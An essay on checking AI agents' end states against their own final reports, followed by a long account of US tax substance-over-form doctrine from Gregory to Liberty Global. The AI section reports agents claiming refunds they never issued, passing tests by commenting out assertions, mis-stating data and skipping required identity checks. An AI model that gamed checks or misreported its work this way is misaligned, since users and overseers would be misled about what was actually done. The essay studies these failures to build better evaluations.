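# Judging AI agents by what actually happened rather than by what they report

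## What an agent says, what it did and what changed

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools (files, commands, databases, web pages) over many steps to complete a task. Companies already use agents to change software, deal with customers and draft legal documents. When an agent stops, it normally writes a final report on what it did and whether the task is done. The person who set the task often reads nothing else. Final reports are wrong often enough that researchers have begun to count the errors and build tests that check the results of the agent's work instead of its report. Tax authorities and auditors had the same problem long before computers, because they depend on accounts from people who know more than they do and who benefit if those accounts look good.

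*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives a simple example that illustrates most of the terms needed here. A customer asks an airline's customer-service agent to change a booking. In its last message, the agent confirms the change and mentions a "refund of $686 processed to your card". The airline's database has no record of a refund. If the agent had crashed or refused, the customer would have gone to someone else for help. Instead, the customer leaves satisfied, and nobody checks until the money fails to arrive.

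NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system runs. The model produces text, usually including a request to call a tool. The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces more text. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A run may involve a few tool calls or thousands. The model never accesses the airline's database directly. It can produce the sentence "your refund has been processed" without producing the request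 that would process a refund, because both are text and nothing in the loop requires them to appear together.

The transcript is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Other authors call it a "log", "trace" or "trajectory". *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) notes that an agent's log may also include file operations and network requests. The end state is the condition of the files, database or accounts once the agent has stopped. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this the "outcome". In its example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

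A checker is a program or procedure that decides whether a run counts as a success. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test built on simulated customer-service conversations, compares the database at the end of the conversation with an annotated goal state. A checker of that kind for the refund would look for $686 going back to the right card, and could ignore everything the agent wrote. When a task has no end state that a program can compare, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides from a transcript or report whether an agent succeeded. In the basic version of Advani's experiment, the judge received the whole conversation, was asked whether the agent had completed the user's task, and answered yes or no with a confidence between 0 and 1. Such a judge sees the claim of a refund and whatever the tools returned, but not the database.

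### Four things that can disagree

In the refund case, the final report records what the agent said, the transcript records what it did, and the end state shows what changed. There is no equally good record of what the customer wanted, so the checker has to substitute for one.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts everything an agent does into reading, writing and communicating. Looking up a reservation is reading, issuing a refund is writing, and telling the customer about it is communicating. Only writing alters the database, so an agent's assurances to a customer leave it unchanged. The paper's method then checks for actions the agent claimed but never took, and for actions it took but never mentioned.

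An agent can also act without producing the intended effect. Suppose it called the refund tool, but the tool returned an error or the call named the wrong reservation. The customer's refund would be missing, just as if the agent had never tried. The customer's account alone doesn't show which of these happened, so a reviewer also needs the transcript.

A report can be wrong even when the end state is right. In one τ-bench run that Cao and colleagues describe, a customer wanted to move a trip from Atlanta to Philadelphia to the following day. The agent booked the flights the checker required and got full marks, but it had told the customer that the second flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool result gave 11 p.m.

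The result a checker expects can also differ from what the customer wanted. In another of their cases, a customer with a family emergency asks to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules make non-cancellable. The agent correctly refuses and offers a new booking for $186, which the customer accepts. The simulated customer's acceptance accidentally included the signal that ends the conversation, so the agent never got to make the booking. The run scored full marks because the checker expected an unchanged database. If the agent had booked the flight, the score would have been zero. Anthropic reports a similar problem with the successor test, τ²-bench, where its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the user better than the expected answer, and failed the test as written. A checker's verdict is therefore usually good evidence of whether the agent did what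 the customer wanted, but it can err in either direction.

### Five cases

Five combinations of these facts come up often enough to need names.

| Case | What the agent reports | What happened | Checker | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success | The task is done | The end state is right and the agent followed required procedure | Pass | The agent confirms that the customer is owed $686, issues it and says so |
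| False success | The task is done | The end state shows that it is not | Fail | The agent announces a refund and the database holds none |
| Honest failure | The task is not done | The end state agrees | Fail | The agent says it cannot issue the refund and passes the customer to a person |
| Gamed pass | Usually, that the task is done | The agent satisfied the checker without doing the task | Pass | The checker looks only for the label "refunded"; the agent sets the label and sends no money |
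| Corrupt success | The task is done | The end state is right but the agent broke required procedure | Pass | The agent refunds the right sum without the identity check that the airline demands |

Advani calls a failed run a "false success" if the agent claims it succeeded and an "honest failure" if the agent admits it failed. An agent that admits failure may be no more capable than one that falsely claims success, but its customer knows to try something else. Some closing messages mix a claim of completion with an apology or a hand-off, and Advani puts these in a third, ambiguous class.

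The gamed pass is close to what Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call "grader gaming", in which a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high score without fulfilling the spirit of the task. Writing for CAISI, the AI centre inside NIST, they found coding agents that passed software tests by commenting out the assertions, the lines that do the testing. If such an agent also reports that the task is done, its user gets the same bad information as in a false success, and the checker's result does not correct it. Counts of false success that start from runs the checker failed, such as Advani's, leave these cases out.

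Corrupt success needs more care, because the term has a wider and a narrower use. The Atlanta run illustrates the narrower one. The customer had asked for the refund to go to a travel certificate, the booking system rejected the certificate, and the agent switched to a gift card without asking, although the airline's policy required explicit confirmation. That is broken procedure behind a correct booking. Cao and colleagues, who introduced the term, also count misstatements. They multiply the benchmark's own verdict (1 or 0) by six further yes-or-no scores, so that a single zero disqualifies the run:

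- whether the agent's actions complied with policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether its claims matched its actions
- whether it reported data accurately
- whether it respected the user's stated wishes
- whether it answered the user's questions

Under that broader definition, the wrong departure time alone would have made the run corrupt. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates faults in what the agent did from faults in what it reported.

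Even in the narrow sense, breaches vary widely in seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for rule-breaking in runs with perfect scores and found agents that skipped a compulsory calculator tool and did the sum in their reply. In one instance, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507. Skipping an identity check before a refund is more serious. Anthropic warns against grading an agent on the exact sequence of its steps, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Yet its own example of a refund test includes some rules of conduct. The test requires a processed refund in the database, but it also requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and refund no more than $100. Under those rules, an agent that refunded $686 would leave a processed refund in the database but would have exceeded its authority.

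### Overclaims

An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) define the term this way in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave coding agents sets of files to review and compared each final report with the recorded tool calls. Their standard example is an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. If an agent skips files and does not mention it, they call this an omission, which they consider misleading but not an overclaim.

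Many reports are both overclaims and false successes, but the two are different. If the airline's agent says it issued a refund but never called the refund tool, its message contradicts both the transcript and the database. But suppose the agent correctly refunds the $686 and says it checked the fare rules first, when the transcript shows no such lookup. The task has succeeded, but the report still contains an overclaim, and someone who believes it has less reason to check the rules again.

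A false success can also occur, at least in principle, without the agent overclaiming. Suppose the refund tool returns a confirmation and the agent passes it on, but the payment system then drops the transaction. The agent's report matches everything it saw, but the customer still has no refund.

The two faults call for different evidence. An evaluator can find an overclaim using only the transcript and the final report, which is useful when the database belongs to somebody else. But the transcript won't show a payment that failed after the last tool result came back, so someone has to check the end state to find it.

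None of these definitions requires an intent to deceive. In their definition, Smyth and colleagues rule out any inference about intent, and Advani defines false success as a mismatch between a claim and the state of the environment. Hamin and Edelman use the loaded word "cheating" but define it by the damage to the measurement's validity. In another of the runs that Cao and colleagues examined, an agent quoted a total of $282 where the tool results implied $542. Bad arithmetic could explain the error, but the customer has the wrong figure either way. People who disagree about whether a refund exists can check the database, while it is much harder to establish what a language model meant. Because these definitions leave intent out, a count of false successes doesn't show how often agents lied.

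### Why tax and accounting are instructive

A taxpayer knows more about their own income than the tax office does, and pays less if the return shows less. A company's managers are in a similar position with investors. How much this distorts the reports seems to depend on whether the reader has another source. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Americans report their wages, which employers also report to the government, with 99 percent accuracy. For income with little or no such reporting, including some farm, rental and sole-proprietor income, the net misreporting rate is about 55 percent. Part of the gap must have other causes, since employers also withhold tax from wages, and the IRS, the US tax agency, finds that compliance is higher still where they do. But the employer's form, like the database in the refund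 example, is a record the reporter did not write. An agent gains no money by announcing a refund. Its stake, if it has one, would come from training that rewarded reports for looking successful, an explanation that Smyth and colleagues propose but did not test.

The other reason is that tax and accounting rules had to deal with reports that are formally correct. A false return is simple to deal with in principle, because the tax office only has to find the missing income. It is harder to deal with a return in which every document is genuine and every rule is satisfied, but the transaction has little effect apart from saving tax. Courts and accountants responded with substance over form, the rule that they tax or report a transaction by its economic effect rather than its legal description. The gamed pass is the same kind of problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025)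 explicitly compares companies' legal tax avoidance to "specification gaming", in which an AI system exploits loopholes in an imperfectly specified goal. Lawyers have argued over the tax version for generations, and the courts have left a long record of which attempts to look past the form held up.

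## How tax courts look past a transaction's legal form

The case that American judges still start from began in 1928 with Evelyn Gregory, who owned all the stock of a company called United Mortgage. Among its assets were 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities, and Gregory wanted to sell those shares and keep the proceeds. The direct way was for United Mortgage to give her the shares as a dividend, but she would then have owed tax on their full value. The Supreme Court, in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), recounted what she did instead:

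1. On September 18, 1928, she set up a new company in Delaware, the Averill Corporation.
2. Three days later, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to Gregory.
3. On September 24, Averill dissolved and distributed everything it owned, which was the Monitor shares, to Gregory.
4. She immediately sold them for $133,333.33.

Averill did no other business in its six days, and Gregory never meant it to.

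The law at the time let a shareholder receive stock tax-free under a "plan of reorganization". It defined a reorganization to include a transfer of assets from one company to another if the first company or its stockholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. Gregory controlled Averill, so the transfer fit the definition. On her reading, she owed no tax on receiving the Averill shares, only on the capital gain from the final sale. She subtracted an apportioned cost of $57,325.45 from the sale price and reported a gain of $76,007.88.

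The Commissioner of Internal Revenue disagreed. According to the appeals court's opinion in the same case, *Helvering v. Gregory*, he treated the transfer to Averill, the issue of Averill's shares and the winding-up as having no legal effect. In his view, Gregory had received a dividend of Monitor shares, taxable at full value, which meant roughly $10,000 more in tax. A specialist tax board sided with Gregory, but the appeals court reversed the board's decision and the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court.

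The Supreme Court had no doubt that taxpayers may reduce or avoid taxes "by means which the law permits", and Gregory's motive would have been irrelevant if she had carried out a real reorganization. The Court asked whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". It read the definition as covering transfers that reorganize a corporate business, and she had reorganized no business. It called her plan "a mere device which put on the form of a corporate reorganization". Averill was a valid company and the transfers had really taken place, but she lost because they weren't a reorganization in that sense. Learned Hand, who wrote the appeals court's opinion, said more generally that a sentence can mean more than its separate words do, and that a transaction can fit every word of a definition even though Congress never meant to cover it.

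Both sides in tax disputes still cite the case, taxpayers for the right to arrange their affairs cheaply and the government for the result.

### Treating several steps as one

Each of Gregory's steps looked ordinary until it was viewed as part of the whole plan. Judges have since developed a separate rule, the step transaction doctrine, for deciding when to tax a series of steps as a single transaction.

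An early example is *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), which the Tax Court summarized in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025). A company negotiated the sale of a property, then saw that it would owe a large tax. It distributed the property to its two shareholders, who conveyed it to the same buyer. The Supreme Court disregarded the transfer to the shareholders and taxed the company as the seller. Five years later, in *United States v. Cumberland Public Service Co.*, the Court respected the form of a sale that shareholders had arranged themselves, after the company refused to sell its assets and they took the assets out of it. In both cases the buyer ended up with the property and the shareholders with the money, so the courts couldn't determine the tax from the end result alone and had to find out who had really made the sale.

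Courts use three tests to decide whether to combine steps:

- **Binding commitment.** When the parties took the first step, were they already legally bound to take the later ones?
- **End result.** Were the steps parts of a single plan, from the outset, to reach a particular result?
- **Mutual interdependence.** Would the legal relations that one step created have been pointless without the rest?

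The binding commitment test is the narrowest and the easiest to apply, because a judge can look for a contract. It is also easy to avoid by not signing one. Gregory controlled every company involved, so she needed no contract to make sure that Averill would dissolve. Her plan would fail the other two tests, though, because she had decided on the outcome beforehand and Averill's only use was to pass on the shares.

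The end result test depends on what people intended, so courts can treat nearly identical deals differently. In the 1970s, McDonald's bought restaurants from several groups of franchise holders and paid in its own stock. One group sold the stock about six months later, and a federal appeals court combined the purchase and the sale because the group had planned from the start to sell. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), the sellers also disposed of their stock within months, but the Tax Court kept the steps separate because it found that they had meant to hold the stock when they accepted it. The doctrine can also favor taxpayers. McDonald's wanted the steps combined in the first case because treating the deal as a purchase gave it larger depreciation deductions.

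### Effect and purpose

Courts can also disregard a single transaction that has no economic substance, even when there are no steps to combine. In *Knetsch v. United States* (1960), a man bought annuity bonds from an insurer for $4,000 in cash and $4 million in notes on which he had no personal liability. The notes cost him 3.5 percent a year, while the bonds grew at 2.5 percent. In the first year he paid $140,000 in interest and borrowed back $99,000 against the bonds' growth, leaving him about $41,000 out of pocket. He expected to deduct the interest, which at 1950s tax rates would have saved him more than that. The Supreme Court disallowed the deduction because, in the words that the Tax Court quotes, he stood to gain nothing of substance "beyond a tax deduction".

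In *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted the transaction's legal form, though the facts were far from clear-cut. Worthen, an Arkansas bank, wanted a new headquarters, but banking regulation kept it from financing the building in the usual way. The Frank Lyon Company, a home furnishings distributor, bought the building for $7.64 million and leased it back to the bank. Lyon put in $500,000 of its own money and borrowed the rest from New York Life, an insurer. For 25 years the bank's rent would match the loan payments. The bank could also buy the building back on set dates, at a price that paid off the loan and returned Lyon's $500,000 with 6 percent interest. Lyon claimed the owner's deductions for depreciation and interest. The government argued that the bank was the real owner and that Lyon had merely lent it $500,000.

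The figures fit the government's description quite well, but the Court still respected the form. It called the deal a "genuine multiple-party transaction" that "business or regulatory realities" had compelled or encouraged. Regulators had ruled out the simpler arrangement, so the parties had a reason other than tax to use the complicated one. Lyon alone owed the money to New York Life and would have been left with the debt if the bank had failed, a risk Knetsch never carried. It also helped that the Treasury had little to lose, since one company or the other would claim the depreciation. Lyon had considered the tax advantages when it agreed to the deal, and the Court didn't hold that against it.

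Cases like these led the appeals courts to ask whether a transaction had real economic effects apart from tax, and whether the taxpayer had a reason for it apart from tax. They disagreed about how to combine the answers. As the Tax Court describes the split, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, required a yes to both questions. Other courts accepted a yes to either, and some, including the Ninth Circuit on the west coast, treated the questions as factors to weigh. Whether a deal passed could therefore depend on which circuit's approach applied.

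Congress settled that disagreement in 2010 by writing the economic substance doctrine into the tax code as section 7701(o). A transaction now has economic substance only if it meets both conditions:

- it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from federal income tax

For this purpose a "transaction" includes a series of transactions, so the taxpayer can't escape by dividing the plan into pieces. If the taxpayer relies on the prospect of profit, the profit expected before tax must be substantial compared with the expected tax benefit, with both converted to present value and fees counted as costs. Congress set no percentage for "substantial".

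### A worked example

Suppose an adviser offers a company a one-year investment. The company pays $40,000 in fees and puts $1,000,000 into an account that earns a guaranteed 5 percent. Through some technical feature of the tax code, the company also gets a $2,000,000 deduction, although it never loses that money. At the 21 percent corporate rate, the deduction saves $420,000 in tax a year later. The table leaves out minor items, such as tax on the interest.

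| Item | Amount | Present value at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Fees | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |
| Repayment after one year | +$1,050,000 | +$1,000,000 |
| **Result before tax** | **+$10,000** | **−$40,000** |
| Tax saved after one year | +$420,000 | +$400,000 |
| **Result with the tax saving** | **+$430,000** | **+$360,000** |

The transaction fails the first condition because it hardly changed the company's economic position apart from tax. The company can show a profit of $10,000, but it could have earned 5 percent without paying any fees, and in present value it loses $40,000. Even the $10,000 would be tiny beside the tax benefit of $420,000. The company also took no real risk and acquired nothing else of use. Failing this condition is enough to lose the deduction.

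To assess purpose, a court would look at why the company made the investment. If the adviser's presentation and the directors' emails discuss only the deduction, the company fails that condition as well. No sensible company would pay $40,000 in fees for this investment without the tax benefit.

Suppose the money instead goes into a risky mining venture with an expected repayment of $1,300,000. The present value of that repayment is about $1,238,000, which leaves an expected profit of about $198,000 after the investment and the fees. The company has a good case on economic effect, because that profit is roughly half the value of the tax benefit and the company could lose its money. But if the directors never looked at the mine's prospects and chose it solely for the deduction, the company fails the purpose condition. Before 2010, a court that accepted either condition could still have allowed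 the deduction. Section 7701(o) requires both, so the company would now lose. If the directors had also wanted the mine's output for their factories, the company could probably satisfy both conditions.

### When the doctrine is relevant

Section 7701(o) applies the two conditions only to a transaction to which the economic substance doctrine "is relevant", and it requires courts to decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the section. Congress did not say what makes the doctrine relevant, and courts disagree about whether relevance is a separate requirement.

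Whether relevance is a separate question might matter when a company needs money and can either borrow or issue shares. Suppose it borrows because interest is deductible and dividends are not. If it has no other substantial reason, a strict judge could say that the loan fails the purpose condition. Yet almost nobody thinks that courts should cancel the deduction. Guidance from Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation in 2010, which Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* discusses, listed this choice among the basic business transactions that the new law was not meant to disturb. If relevance is a separate question, a court can settle the case on that question without examining the company's motives.

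The Tax Court took that view in November 2025, in a case about a Texas eye surgeon, Sunil Patel. He had set up two small insurance companies of his own to insure his medical businesses. The businesses deducted their premiums, and small insurers could choose to pay tax only on their investment income, so money could move between Patel's companies and largely escape income tax. The premiums came to just over $4.5 million during the years in dispute. Over the same years, his businesses kept buying commercial insurance, often against the same risks, for $68,000 to $106,000 a year.

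The Tax Court first asked whether the doctrine was relevant. In an opinion that 17 other judges joined, Judge Jones reasoned that Congress had made relevance a condition for using the two-part test, so it had to be a separate question or the word would be redundant. She then looked at how courts had used the doctrine before 2010. They had often applied it to insurance, including in *Malone & Hyde v. Commissioner* (1995), which resembled Patel's case. There, a company had routed premiums to its own Bermuda insurer, which had only $120,000 in capital and depended on the parent's guarantee. Jones concluded from these precedents that the doctrine was relevant to Patel's case.

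The court ruled against Patel in the rest of the opinion. His insurers had paid 51 percent of their premiums into a pool that sent much of the money back within a year, and the court found no meaningful change in his economic position. The court also had emails showing his purpose, including one in which his assistant asked "what the max is that we can pay into the captive", meaning his insurance company. Someone who asks to pay the highest possible premium probably isn't looking for insurance. The business plan for his first insurer was written after he had decided to create it. Patel also argued that Congress had invited small insurers by giving them a tax break, but the separate inquiry didn't help him because the court had already ruled in 2024 that his arrangement wasn't insurance.

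### Project Soy

The competing view comes from a much larger case, involving the telecommunications group Liberty Global. In 2017 Congress rewrote the rules for taxing American companies' foreign profits. Section 245A let a US company deduct certain dividends from foreign subsidiaries, so it could bring those profits home untaxed. A companion provision taxed much of those subsidiaries' income each year, which limited how much would escape tax altogether. The two provisions took effect on different dates, and Liberty Global used the gap in 2018, as the law firm Davis Polk explains in *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court on economic substance doctrine* (2026).

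In *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), Judge Allison Eid of the Tenth Circuit describes a plan that Liberty Global called Project Soy. The company and its foreign affiliates made changes to corporate form and capital structure that generated foreign earnings, then sold a subsidiary before the last day of the tax year. Tax law treats part of the gain on selling a foreign subsidiary as a dividend, up to the amount of such earnings, and Liberty Global claimed the section 245A deduction for that part. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) puts the earnings at $2.4 billion, the same amount as the disputed deduction. Liberty Global sued for a refund of $110 million, though at the 21 percent rate a $2.4 billion deduction could save up to $504 million in tax.

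The trial court ruled for the government and held that relevance was not a separate question from the two-part test. On April 21, 2026, the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, voted two to one to uphold the result. Judge Michael Murphy found that several of the steps weren't economically meaningful apart from their tax benefits, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026).

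The court judged the whole restructuring, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). That mattered because the sale of a subsidiary is a real event and might well have passed on its own. The company had already conceded that the first three steps had no substance of their own, a stipulation PwC discusses in *US Court of Appeals rules against Liberty Global*.

The majority said that the doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the code "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress", as quoted by Proskauer. This leaves no separate relevance test like the Tax Court's. A judge who finds that a transaction lacks substance and that Congress didn't intend the benefit has in effect decided both that the doctrine is relevant and that the transaction fails it.

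### Predictability against abuse

Liberty Global's supporters object that nobody can plan around such a standard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asking the full court to rehear the case, quoted Eid's complaint that the majority had handed the government "a blank check" to attack transactions it dislikes. It is hard to know what Congress did not intend. In *Gregory* the judges had to interpret the word "reorganization", and a six-day company with no business fit it poorly. Project Soy, however, depended on a gap created by effective dates that Congress had itself enacted, so a judge has to infer from the general design of the 2017 law that lawmakers would have rejected the result. The Treasury had tried to close the gap with a retroactive regulation, but the trial judge in this case threw it out in 2022 because the department had skipped the required public comment. A company could fairly complain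 that the government then reached the same result by other means.

The supporters also have a precedent in *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner* (2017), which the law firm Crowell & Moring raises in *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026). A family used an export tax break to move more than $5 million into tax-free retirement accounts, and the Sixth Circuit, an appeals court in Cincinnati, let them keep the benefit because Congress had written both provisions to work that way. Section 7701(o) raises the stakes because a taxpayer who guesses wrong also owes a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the return didn't disclose the facts, and can't use good faith as a defense. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, based its brief in another case on fair notice and argued that the doctrine doesn't apply to a choice among options the code allows.

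The government's side argues that literal compliance can't be a defense, because the doctrine exists for transactions that comply literally. A taxpayer who breaks a specific rule loses under that rule, so the doctrine isn't needed there. Gregory met every element of the definition and lost. If a drafting gap were a safe harbor, the companies with the best advisers could exploit each gap until Congress closed it. *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026), on the blog Federal Tax Procedure, called the steps of Project Soy "farcical". The government's July filing called them "economically meaningless", as Pinner reported in *Keep Liberty Global's Loss In $2.4B Tax Row, 10th Circ. Told* (2026).

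The abuse argument is stronger on the facts of Project Soy, because a company that concedes three of its steps were empty can hardly claim to be surprised by a challenge. The predictability argument is stronger for a future taxpayer who makes an ordinary choice for tax reasons. That taxpayer will find little help in the majority's wording. According to Davis Polk, the trial court had refused to recognize any exemption for basic business transactions.

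The Tax Court's method is also incomplete, because a judge looking for precedents must decide how broadly to describe the transaction. Section 245A was enacted in 2017 and had no case law by 2018, so Project Soy had no precedent if described as a use of that section. It had precedents going back to *Gregory* if described as a chain of internal steps that served only to create a deduction. Judge Jones noted that courts are still as free as they were before 2010 to apply the doctrine in new settings.

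Liberty Global asked for a rehearing on June 5, 2026, warning of broad confusion among taxpayers, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million Tax Refund Appeal* (2026). The Tenth Circuit refused on August 17, with three of the twelve participating judges voting to rehear the case. Judge Eid, writing for the three, said the majority's standard gave "too much deference to courts and the government" and that she would follow the Tax Court in requiring a real threshold inquiry. The company had 90 days, until mid-November, to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, unless a justice extended the deadline. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the company has done so.

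## How often the tax doctrines have been enforced

Lawyers usually learn these doctrines from a few famous cases, which give little idea of how often the government wins. In *Corporate Shams*, Blank and Staudt (2012) tried to find out by reading all 919 federal tax cases that the Supreme Court decided between 1909 and 2011. Of these, 364 concerned corporate taxes. In 137 of those, the government argued that the company had abused the tax law, even though the company could claim to have followed the law's wording.

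The two law professors picked out the 137 by reading the government's briefs, because the Court often decides a case without discussing every argument. This took some judgment, since only two briefs in a century mentioned a tax "shelter" and the others used words like "avoidance" and "manipulation". The group also includes disputes about depreciation and the timing of income, which fall outside the doctrines described so far.

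The government won most of these cases, probably 89 of 137, or 65 percent. The article gives the rate as 61 percent in another passage, but a separate breakdown also adds up to 89 wins. The government still did somewhat worse than in other tax cases. Its likelihood of winning was 7 or 8 percentage points lower when abuse was alleged. That gap could be due to chance, but in cases after the Second World War it was 18 points and statistically significant.

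### What predicted a government win

Blank and Staudt recorded whether each brief alleged any of five warning signs. They then used probit regression, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how each allegation changed the government's chance of winning.

| What the government alleged | Estimated change in its chance of winning | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| The company claimed a refund | +22 to +28 points | Yes |
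| The company's accounting was irregular | +15 to +22 points | In two of three models |
| An outside party took part, with no allegation of multiple steps or lack of purpose | −36 points | Yes |
| The transaction had several steps, with no allegation of an outside party or lack of purpose | −35 points | Yes |
| The company had no business purpose, with no allegation of an outside party or multiple steps | +29 points | No |

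Framing may explain the refund result, since a company that asks the Treasury for money perhaps looks worse to a judge than one that underpays by the same amount. The accounting result is easier to understand, because a typical irregularity was a company reporting one income to its investors and another to the IRS. The government won 80 percent of the cases in which it pointed to an irregularity of this kind.

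Outside parties probably hurt the government's case because they make a deal look like a real bargain. That fits *Frank Lyon*, where the Court stressed that several independent parties had taken part.

Blank and Staudt also report that the government gains 50 points when it alleges both an outside party and several steps, and they advise its lawyers to use the two together. Their reading seems too generous, because the 50 points measure the extra effect of the combination, on top of two separate effects that were both strongly negative. The government won 60 percent of the cases with both features, slightly less than its overall rate. The combination seems to cancel much of the damage that either feature does alone, without making the case especially strong.

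The most surprising result is that alleging a lack of business purpose made no significant difference in any of the models. Companies nearly always offer some business reason, so the two sides' arguments may cancel out. The researchers also coded only what the government alleged, not whether it was true, so an allegation backed by embarrassing emails, like those in Patel's case, counts the same as one with no evidence.

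The full model gives the government a 62 percent chance in *Court Holding*, which the government won, and 28 percent in *Cumberland*, which it lost. The model predicts the right winner in about 106 of the 137 cases, or 77 percent, compared with 65 percent for always predicting a government win. But the researchers mostly tested it on the cases they had used to build it. The Court also decided 93 of the cases before 1950, and none of them involved the 2010 statute, which covers only later transactions.

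### Why court cases are a biased sample

A dispute reaches the Supreme Court only if the IRS notices the transaction and challenges it, the two sides fail to settle, the loser appeals and the Court agrees to hear the case. Cases drop out at every stage, and those that remain are not a random sample.

Suppose the government gives up whenever a company has a good business reason for its deal. The remaining companies would all have weak reasons, so business purpose would do little to explain which of them won, even though it had determined which companies the government pursued. Blank and Staudt discuss this example and reply that companies also choose their cases, so the lopsided disputes settle and the close ones go to court. They say their preliminary work on selection supports their findings. Even so, a win rate among close cases is weak evidence of how the doctrine works in ordinary ones,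 and no evidence of how it applies to transactions that the IRS never examined.

CFO Brew's *IRS examines a tiny percentage of large partnership tax returns* (2026) reports that the IRS examined 2.7 percent of 2011 returns from partnerships with more than $10 million in assets, or about 3,800 returns. For 2023, it had examined less than 0.1 percent, or fewer than 335 returns, although the number of such partnerships had more than doubled. The 2023 figure may still rise, because the IRS normally has three years to act on a return.

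### The penalty and the disclosure rule

Congress attached a penalty to section 7701(o) of 20 percent of the underpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not disclose the transaction. Without the penalty, a taxpayer whose aggressive plan failed would owe only the tax it should have paid anyway, so it would have little to lose by trying. In the earlier example, the company that saved $420,000 through an empty investment would have to pay the $420,000 plus a penalty of $84,000, or a penalty of $168,000 if it had not disclosed the investment.

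Good faith is no defense to this penalty, so even a careful legal opinion in the company's favor doesn't reduce it, though one might reduce most other penalties for inaccurate returns.

The disclosure rule is less clear than the percentages. Hani and Tebbs (2024), in *Longstanding Questions on Economic Substance Penalties Resurface Amidst Rising Tide of Cases*, point out that the Treasury never issued regulations defining adequate disclosure. In 2010 the IRS announced that it would accept disclosure only on certain forms, but in 2022 its own lawyers conceded that this announcement didn't bind taxpayers. They were reviewing a small insurance arrangement that the taxpayer had fully described on a different form, and they thought that disclosure was probably adequate. Hani and Tebbs, who practice tax law at a private firm, argue that a taxpayer should only have to give the IRS an "adequate clue",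 a standard courts use elsewhere in tax law.

Even a taxpayer who knew exactly what to disclose might hesitate. Disclosing the facts eliminated an older penalty for understating tax. Under the 2010 rule, disclosure only halves the penalty, and it may attract an audit. A company that expects the IRS to miss its transaction therefore has a reason not to disclose it.

### Twelve years of executive approval

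The IRS made the new rule hard to use almost immediately. Within months of the law's passage, it told examiners of large businesses to get an executive's approval before proposing the penalty. In July 2011 it extended the requirement to the doctrine itself and set out four steps:

1. The examiner reviewed 18 factors suggesting that the doctrine was not appropriate.
2. If the examiner still thought it might apply, they looked for circumstances that supported using it.
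3. The examiner answered seven more questions. One asked whether another rule, such as the step transaction doctrine, fit the case better, in which case the examiner had to use that rule instead.
4. The examiner applied to a director of field operations, who consulted IRS lawyers and, if inclined to approve, gave the taxpayer a chance to respond.

The examiner also had to notify the taxpayer before starting on the four steps.

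A 2024 investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists traced parts of this procedure to a 66-page letter that tax lawyers had sent the IRS six months earlier. The letter asked for extensive restrictions, and the directive copied three of its sentences. The official who issued the directive had recently worked at Skadden, a law firm whose attorneys helped prepare the letter. The copied sentences only summarize the statute, so they are weak evidence of influence. The directive also granted several of the letter's main requests, which matters more. The IRS replied that it values comments from the people its policies affect, and cited an inspector general's finding that it had not favored large companies.

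The approval procedure seems to have discouraged examiners. One told ICIJ about wanting to use the doctrine against a wealthy individual who had avoided millions in tax, but IRS lawyers thought getting approval was too much trouble, and the examiner never tried again.

The IRS dropped the executive approval requirement on April 22, 2022. An examiner then needed only an immediate supervisor's approval and could argue economic substance alongside other doctrines. The official reason, quoted in The Tax Adviser's *Memo removes IRS procedural requirements for economic substance arguments* (2023), was to bring the penalty into line with others that don't need executive approval. An IRS official later said the agency had first required approval because it was unfamiliar with the doctrine, according to EY's *US IRS will consider applying the economic substance doctrine*. The IRS also told its inspector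 general that it had since gained experience and become comfortable with the doctrine. That explanation fits poorly with how rarely it had used the 2010 version. An IRS agent had complained to the inspector general about the directive in January 2022, but no public evidence shows that the complaint caused the change.

### Why nobody can count the cases

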